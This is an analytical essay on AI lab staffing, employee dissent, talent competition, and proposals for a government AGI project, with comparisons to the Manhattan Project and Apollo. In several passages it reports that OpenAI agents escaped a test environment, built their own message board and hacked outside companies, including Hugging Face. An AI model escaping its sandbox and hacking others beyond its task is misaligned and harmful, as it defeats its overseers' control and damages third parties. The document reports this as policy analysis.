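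Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job over the weekend. On Monday about 500 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too. The other three gave in, and Altman returned that week. Only one of the four was still on the board a year later.

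OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff keep working for them. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft. If the directors had held out, they would have controlled a company with almost no employees, and Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board above it, would have taken over most of the research.

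Altman's dismissal was only an indirect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed as interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors never gave the staff a full explanation, and a clear warning about a particular model might have divided the employees. Money also mattered, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some employees may have signed the letter threatening to quit out of loyalty, and others because nearly everyone else had.

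At Los Alamos, Bacher's threat to resign had kept the Army from putting the scientists in uniform. OpenAI's staff had much more power than he did, because they could leave together for an employer willing to hire them all. They used that power to defeat the company's board, the only people who could legally have ordered the company to stop.

### The hiring contest of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by hiring their researchers. It invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often approached researchers himself, according to OODA Loop.

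The most famous pay figures are unreliable. Altman claimed that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that this was misleading, and one researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Meta denied receiving one. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, but Meta did not publish the terms. The Wall Street Journal had better evidence for ordinary pay. It calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, using financial data that the company had shown investors.

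Anthropic did not try to match Meta's offers. Dario Amodei argued that doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. The available data suggest that most employees stayed anyway.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
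| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The first column comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire. It covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so it mostly predates Meta's campaign. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Its researchers said some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff.

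The second column comes from Zeki Data, a British data company that tracked 20,900 people at ten companies from public information. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports its results. A high ratio can reflect fast growth as much as loyalty. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, and a company full of recent recruits has few people ready to leave. DeepMind's decline is harder to explain this way, because its ratio was about 12 to 1 in early 2023.

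### How departures shrink a lead

Many of the people who leave go directly to a competitor. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models. Google had brought him back two years earlier, in a deal that press reports valued at $2.7 billion. Within a day of Shazeer's departure, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, left DeepMind for Anthropic.

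Adding staff departures to the race model shows how they could raise the risk of disaster. If departing staff help the runner-up close a fraction *f* of the leader's lead, the lead falls from Δ to (1 − *f*)Δ, and the leader's safety level falls to (1 − *f*)Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, enmity *e* of 0.25 and *f* = 0.5, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. Nobody has measured *f*. One person usually knows only part of a system, and methods go out of date quickly, so a single departure probably matters much less than the loss of a whole team.

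Other researchers start their own companies. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and soon founded Safe Superintelligence. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. That August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. A new team makes the race more dangerous only if it is strong enough to compete.

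Fortune (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised about $2 billion for her new company, Thinking Machines, in July 2025. Six months later OpenAI hired back several of her senior researchers, including co-founder Barret Zoph. Investors will fund a famous researcher before there is a product, but the new company's staff are also free to leave.

Companies can protect a lead by publishing less, but this may drive researchers away. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said DeepMind's hiring figures worsened around the same time. DeepMind was also reorganizing its work around Gemini, so the embargo may have had only a small effect. State weapons programs could keep their results secret without this problem because their scientists had no competitor to join.

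### Would a pause cost a company its staff?

Kennedy worried that top scientists would not spend a nuclear test moratorium preparing for experiments that might never happen. AI companies have more reason to worry, because their researchers can find similar work at other companies nearby. If a company paused alone and investors expected it to fall behind, its shares would also lose value, and unvested shares would give employees less reason to stay.

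There is little direct evidence on whether employees would leave a company that chose to fall behind in the AI race. The closest comes from five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan. They attributed the recent departures partly to frustration over Google's position in the race, along with higher pay and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. If employees leave because their company is behind, they would probably also leave one that chose to fall behind.

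But a former DeepMind engineer gave nearly the opposite reason for leaving. He said people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, then suddenly had to build products. A pause that gave them time for research might have kept some of them. Companies' own pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks at first, too short to show who would leave during a long one. Companies would also worry much less about losing staff if all the leading ones paused together, because employees who wanted to keep training larger models would have few places to go.

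### The price of speaking

Employees can also use their freedom to slow a company down by refusing some work, warning outsiders or organizing with colleagues. Until 2024, warning outsiders could cost former OpenAI employees their shares. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested.

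Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he expected to lose made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause, which he claimed not to have known about. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause, released former employees from their promises and let Kokotajlo keep his shares. Such an agreement could keep people quiet even if the company never enforced it, since few would risk losing most of their savings.

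The same month, Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up their team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. His departure took safety expertise to a competitor rather than out of the industry, but it left OpenAI with one fewer senior critic.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors and regulators, and not to punish employees who went public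 after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, and the largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. A researcher who trains models and notices the same danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Neither law gives much protection to someone who tells a newspaper about a risk that is entirely legal.

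### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of competing companies began to organize together in 2026. In February, Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter on military uses of AI while the government was pressing companies to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. They argued that the government was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand," as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

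A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

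*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from that evening with 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Within days the total had passed 1,300, according to Willison (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes a count that puts the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages use rough staff totals from LinkedIn, but clearly most employees did not sign.

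Many senior people signed the letter, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it, so it was a weak test of whether employees will oppose their employers. Even so, 267 people on the first evening's list, almost a quarter, kept their names private. The public could read the letter immediately, whereas the Army controlled how the petition from Szilard and his 70 signers reached the president.

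In their comments, the signers explained why they thought companies could not act alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was making all the companies do as little as possible about catastrophic risks. Jeff Klingner, also at Google, argued that coordination would become possible once people in the United States, China and the companies knew that the others wanted to slow down too.

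The list of signers matters for the race model because rivals may overestimate one another's enmity. If two companies each believe the other will never slow down, learning that many of the other's researchers want a slowdown could make an agreement easier, though the companies might not keep it. The signers also disagreed. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate but feared a race with China, and his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its advantage. No one has published a comparable list from Chinese companies.

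### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed the July letter. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. In posts that drew more than 100 million views, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the danger. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that Anthropic's staff had taken it in, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

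Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares that would have started to vest two months later, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He was therefore probably not trying to raise the company's value before it sold shares to the public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI too. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he warned about what the pressure would do later. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping to justify moving faster.

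The next day Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade was above 10%, and he said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He added that the risk from current models was low. It is unusual for a senior employee to say this in public and keep working on the problem.

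Coxon could tell everyone why he was leaving Anthropic, whereas Rotblat had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. Neither departure stopped the work, at Anthropic or on the bomb. A company with thousands of employees can replace one researcher. It would have much more trouble if a large part of a training team refused to start a particular run, but nobody has yet publicly organized such a refusal at a frontier AI company. Public resignations can still help outsiders, including regulators, who would otherwise have to rely on the company's own account of its risks.

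### Clearances and closed sites

Governments could make it harder for AI researchers to leave with secrets by requiring security clearances or moving the work to closed sites. A clearance involves a background investigation and a legal duty to protect classified information. Sebastien Laye's Washington Examiner article cites a forecasting workshop whose participants saw a serious gap in private companies' defenses against foreign spies.

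Such controls would reduce some leaks. They would also make it much harder to hire away a competitor's team, so a leader would keep more of its lead and could be more cautious. Pausing would also be less risky, as it was for the closed Soviet laboratories. But vetting did not catch Fuchs, and scientists in even the closed Russian cities needed to be paid. Clearances would also exclude many of the people who now do this work, since the United States generally gives them only to citizens. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States.

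The same rules would have suppressed most of the dissent of 2024 to 2026. Cleared employees can take complaints to inspectors general and congressional committees, but they risk prosecution if they reveal classified information to the public. They might not know enough about a rival project to write a joint letter with its staff. Someone like Coxon could still resign, but he might be unable to explain what had alarmed him, and losing his clearance could shut him out of similar work.

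A company can guard against theft by limiting who can copy its model weights and logging every attempt, while leaving its employees free to criticize it. Coxon and Hubinger warned the public without releasing weights or training methods. These controls would not keep researchers from taking what they remember to a competitor, so a government that wanted to protect a lead completely would still have a reason to restrict where researchers could work.

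## Proposals for a government AGI project since 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed two months earlier, predicted that the US government would soon restrict AI researchers much as it had restricted the physicists at Los Alamos. In "IV. The Project", an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, probably by 2028, to build AGI for the state. This would be a national AGI project, meaning a single effort to build AGI under a government's direction, whoever formally owns it. It would not require nationalization, in which a government takes ownership of a company.

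### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's case has five steps:

1. AGI will soon lead to superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, and superintelligence will decide military power. A lead of a few months could be decisive in a war, and by the early 2030s the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete.
2. Start-ups cannot protect such a system from foreign spies. Keeping China out would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centers and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and companies cannot provide all of this without the government.
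3. No chief executive should command a weapon of this kind. The special boards that were supposed to restrain AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", as when OpenAI's directors failed to remove Altman.
4. Competing companies will not slow down at the most dangerous moment, and regulation will be too slow to make them.
5. Once officials understand this, the state will take charge, Congress will provide trillions of dollars, and the leading companies will agree to merge "voluntarily". (The quotation marks are his.)

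Aschenbrenner insists that he is mainly predicting a government project, although he also thinks it is the only sane option. He cites the pandemic as an example of how fast a government can change course. In late February 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of annual output. Aschenbrenner expects AI to cause a similar shock, perhaps when a model helps a novice make a biological weapon or when officials discover Chinese spies inside the leading companies.

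The merged project might be a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government. The government's relationship with it would resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Aschenbrenner concedes that this would leave more in private hands than the nuclear program does, since contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. He also proposes that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies could sell civilian products based on the technology, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers.

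The argument about spies is the strongest of the five steps, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would justify the project by itself. But it only shows that the model weights need a government's protection, which the government could require from several separate companies, as it does from the firms that build stealth aircraft. The case for merging the companies depends on the fourth step. In the race model, merged companies would have no reason to overtake one another, and the new project could use its lead over foreign rivals to take more precautions, provided the merger did not make those rivals hurry too.

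The leading companies had not merged by late 2026, but his forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

### What the Commission recommended

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made a government AGI program the first of its 32 recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

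One of the two main tools that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024 was funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", along with authority for the government to sign multiyear contracts with them. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, and a company is more willing to build a data center if it knows the government will still be paying when the building is finished.

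The other tool was a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels that the government can attach to defense orders. A supplier has to fill a DX order before any order with a lower rating or none, so a manufacturer of chips or gas turbines would have to serve the project before its other customers. Groves's AAA rating worked in much the same way.

Neither tool would create a state laboratory. The recommendation did not specify a site, director or budget, and it contained no rules on secrecy or safety. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the details were up to the executive branch. He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also relied on contracts with industry.

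Kuiken was right about who did the work, but the contract terms matter more. The government owned everything DuPont produced at Hanford, and DuPont earned a fee of one dollar. Under the Commission's proposal, an AI company could apparently keep its model and continue selling it. It would then receive money from both the government and its customers, and would probably receive more from each if it moved faster. A contract could also pay for precautions or make payment depend on them, but the commissioners did not ask for that.

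Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI. He answered that there were risks to confront along the way, but he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. A lack of evidence cannot weaken that assumption, and a similar fear of missing a Soviet buildup had helped create the missile gap. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. His advice as a commissioner may have been sincere, as the Air Force's missile estimates may have been, but Palantir's industry stood to gain from it.

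### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

Congress did not fund a government AGI project in 2025, but the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, adopted the comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). The department later posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports.

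In practice, the Department of Energy first offered land. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Private companies were to build the data centers and the power supplies on land leased from the department.

On November 24, 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which began the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Genesis Mission is a program for using AI in science, though *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, treats the order as part of a plan to win a race to superintelligence. Trump may well want to win such a race ("Whoever wins AI wins", he told a reporter in September 2026).

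The order requires the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no new money, which only Congress can appropriate. In December the department announced about $320 million of investments in the mission and agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

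The companies thus became the department's partners and suppliers. They kept their models, staff and customers. Groves could set the pace of work on the bomb or stop it, but the order gave the department no power to set the companies' pace or stop a training run.

### Who has the money and the computers

Brookings put the cost of the Manhattan Project in 1996 dollars, and its figure comes to about $45 billion today because American prices have a little more than doubled. Adjusting the original wartime figure by consumer prices alone gives about $35 billion. Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter of 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. At that rate, they would spend $45 billion roughly every three weeks.

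Because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s, the Manhattan Project's share of national output is a fairer measure of the national effort. That share peaked at about 0.4%, which *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) equates to $100 billion a year today. Even by this measure, the four companies plan to spend about seven times as much.

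| Effort | Spending |
| --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, total cost in today's prices | About $45 billion |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of output, applied to today's economy | About $100 billion a year |
| Hypothetical national AGI project, as estimated by Epoch AI | About $240 billion a year |
| Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | About $725 billion |
| Genesis Mission, investments announced in December 2025 | About $0.3 billion |

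The companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and many of their AI chips serve customers rather than train new models. The total also covers competing firms, each of which can use only its own share.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, estimated in June 2025 that a single project spending about $240 billion a year, or roughly 0.8% of US output, could assemble the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. By the end of 2027, it could then carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The chips would draw more than 7 gigawatts of power, so the project would need the government's help to find enough electricity.

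The estimate depends on a government putting nearly all of that money into one effort, and on training methods that work across so many chips. It is an upper range for what a determined government might do, and it is not evidence that the result would be AGI. Companies have since planned to spend much more than Epoch's hypothetical budget, which suggests that a government could gather more computing power by pooling what companies already own than by buying its own.

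Pooling would put the government in charge of an industry on which much of the stock market depends. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), thinks this dependence is why AI is not a new Manhattan Project. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. Officials who took over the AI companies would therefore share some of the investors' reasons to keep developing AI.

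The government would mainly contribute authority and protection. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how Army units built and guarded the Manhattan Project's secret cities so that the scientists could work. Companies can buy chips without the Army, but they cannot put their orders ahead of everyone else's or defend a data center against another state's intelligence service.

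### Electricity never had a Manhattan Project

The economics and technology writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's premises would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity spread quickly, gave its users an enormous advantage, and became essential to making and running weapons. But private inventors and companies developed it, and private companies still supply most of it in the United States. The government also buys steel, explosives and computers without owning the industries that make them.

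Tabarrok argues that armed forces usually need to keep only the last steps of production secret. A country with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. He considers nuclear weapons an exception because governments control so much of the process from start to finish.

He also used Aschenbrenner's own evidence against him. Aschenbrenner had stressed that a language model achieves much more with software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14% to 23% with such software. If military uses also depend on additions like this, and on secret information about plans and targets, the armed forces could buy an ordinary commercial model and keep only the additions secret.

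Readers who disagreed with Tabarrok pointed out that the added software is cheap and that a small company can write it in months. The expensive part is the trained model, and a spy can get all of it by copying the weights, which isn't possible with a power station. The American government's limits on selling advanced chips to China suggest that it, too, sees the computing power behind a model as the part worth keeping from a rival.

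The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 also counts against Tabarrok's argument. As Gibbons recounts, the agents set up their own message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. Commercial models can evidently do some military work, at least in hacking, without a secret last step in which military engineers turn them into weapons.

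Tabarrok's examples still show that a technology's military importance does not by itself lead a government to take over the industry. His argument is much weaker as a response to the fear of theft. Whether he is right about AGI depends largely on how much of its military value is already in the model weights.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Scientists knew when they had built a bomb, but AI has no such endpoint, and a country can gain from it for decades by using it well in schools, factories and armed forces. CNAS therefore doubts that the country with the most advanced models will necessarily gain the most. That doubt is reasonable if AI keeps improving gradually. But if an early AGI could improve itself fast enough to leave every rival behind, as Aschenbrenner expects, the months around its invention might matter more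 than decades of good use.

### Apollo as a model

Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, want a large national program modeled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. They estimate that the two programs took similar shares of American output. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with one intended use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced guidance and propulsion technology that both companies and the armed forces could use.

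Chessen and Martell's main concern is that people would distrust AI if it came out of a secret weapons program, as they distrust nuclear power. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but many Americans associate it with bombs and radiation, and this slowed its growth. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest to build data centers and power stations, because China is especially good at such projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and each year it added five times as much power generation as the United States.

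An Apollo-style program would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, much as government advisers once spread new farming methods. It would fund energy, scientific data and safety research. It would also support technical approaches that companies neglect, in case today's methods don't lead to AGI.

Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that openness lets spies in. Chessen and Martell partly accept this, since they want to protect expensive models from theft, and they thought training one model might cost $100 billion by 2027. An Apollo program for AGI would therefore include a closed laboratory. Kuiken's point about contractors also makes the two historical programs look more alike, because companies built most of the hardware for both.

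Apollo was part of a race, and Kennedy had set a public deadline for it. In January 1967, a capsule fire killed three astronauts during a ground rehearsal, after engineers had accepted pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin. NASA then flew no astronauts for 21 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and still landed on the moon in 1969. The program's openness made the failure impossible to hide but did not prevent it. NASA could halt flights for so long because Congress kept funding it and it had no customers to lose. A government AGI project that worked mainly through contracts with AI companies would depend on firms that do have customers to lose.

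### Who would give the orders

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the nuclear comparison misleads policymakers in several ways, one of which concerns command. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the heads of AI companies make similarly personal decisions about releasing models that could harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas executives have no democratic mandate and answer mainly to investors.

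Another difference is surety, the American nuclear planners' term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control at all times. Governments lock nuclear weapons away, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Gibbons cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that a company may lose control of a model even before it goes on sale. She wants stricter standards for test environments, delays before companies release more capable models, and strict limits on AI that improves itself.

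Aschenbrenner could accept nearly all of Gibbons's diagnosis, since he also objects to chief executives having this much power. But she wants rules that apply to every developer, while he thinks events will move too fast for rules. Her example of the president's sole control of nuclear weapons also raises a problem for a national project. Many Americans are uneasy about that control, and a project under presidential command could extend it to a technology with many more uses.

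The safeguards she lists might also be weaker in an AGI project. A president who orders a nuclear strike needs officers to carry it out, and they can refuse. Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), warns that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work, making it easier for a small group to seize power. He also notes that Truman did not learn of the Manhattan Project until he became president. The Senate could confirm the AGI project's leaders, as Aschenbrenner proposes, without Congress learning what they were doing.

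### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom's alternative is to leave AGI to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. In his main example, a single American company sells several classes of shares with different voting rights. A foreign country, even a rival of the United States, might be allowed to own up to 20%. The American government would still regulate the company and could forbid a dangerous product or halt development. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Some of the data centers would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the American government broke its promise.

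Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom calculates a coefficient of about 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and nobody else owns. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership slightly lower, at 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison is more informative about income than about control, because anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, for example, but a few people hold the controlling stakes.

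Bostrom, who helped devise the race model, also hopes that investors in a foreign company will be less desperate to beat it. In a small extension of the model, the runner-up's stake in the leader removes a fraction *q* of its enmity, so that *e* becomes (1 − *q*)*e*. The leader can then choose a safety level of Δ/((1 − *q*)*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 1 and *q* = 0.2, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. A 20% holding might remove much less than 20% of a government's enmity, because dividends do little to make up for military weakness.

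Bostrom expects rivals such as China to continue their own projects, partly because the American government might stop the company from selling them its best models. He thinks shares in the company might make those projects slightly smaller or less urgent. If everyone came to see that racing was extremely dangerous, the shares might also help persuade a rival to step back.

Bostrom's plan would leave the commercial incentives largely as they are, since shareholders everywhere want a return. It also depends on the American government keeping its promise just when the company becomes extraordinarily valuable. Bostrom admits AGI companies would be tempting targets for expropriation, especially if people blamed them for lost jobs. Defense contractors protect themselves by placing factories in many politicians' districts, but an AI company employs few people relative to its value. He hopes politicians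 and wealthy people who own shares would defend its property rights.

The government has considerable control over defense contractors it does not own. It is their main customer, vets their staff, places its own officials in their plants and can make them fill its orders first. If AI advanced very quickly, Bostrom thinks the government might have to put representatives inside an AGI company too, or even form a partnership with it. The result would look much like Aschenbrenner's joint venture, except that foreigners could own part of the company and the government would have promised not to seize it.

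## Would a national project recreate the Cold War race?

Each side in the nuclear arms race had a state weapons program. A national AGI project would give the United States one. Whether that recreated the Cold War race would depend on what China already has and how its government responded.

### China's companies and their government

Private money pays for most Chinese AI. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which paid for its early models. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In May 2026 it announced that its AI work had entered "full-scale commercialisation", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Two start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong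 Kong in January 2026. The state invests too, but the national AI fund it set up in early 2025 was worth 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of Alibaba's pledge.

The Chinese government's authority over these companies is much greater than its investment in them. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to help the intelligence services, and a company must pass a security review before it offers a chatbot to the public. In 2026 the government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. It reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while it investigated the purchase. In September the cyberspace regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*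 (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent professors and executives of state companies for years. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives to avoid the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose people by their work's importance to the country, rather than by rank alone. It is unclear how many people this affects.

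China tightened its travel controls in September with rules that allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) adds that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Soviet officials used closed cities for much the same purpose. But none of these reports mentions a ban on moving between Chinese companies, so the controls protect China's knowledge from foreigners but don't stop an engineer from taking Alibaba's knowledge to DeepSeek. They may also persuade ambitious engineers to emigrate before they become important enough to be restricted.

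### Is there a Chinese AGI program?

There is no public evidence that China has a single, state-directed effort to build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and sets a target of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

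Chinese companies also give away much of their work. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Alibaba has done the same with many of its Qwen models. A state weapons program would be very unlikely to publish its designs. But for a company that is behind, open release is an inexpensive way to win users, and the company can stop at any time. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025.

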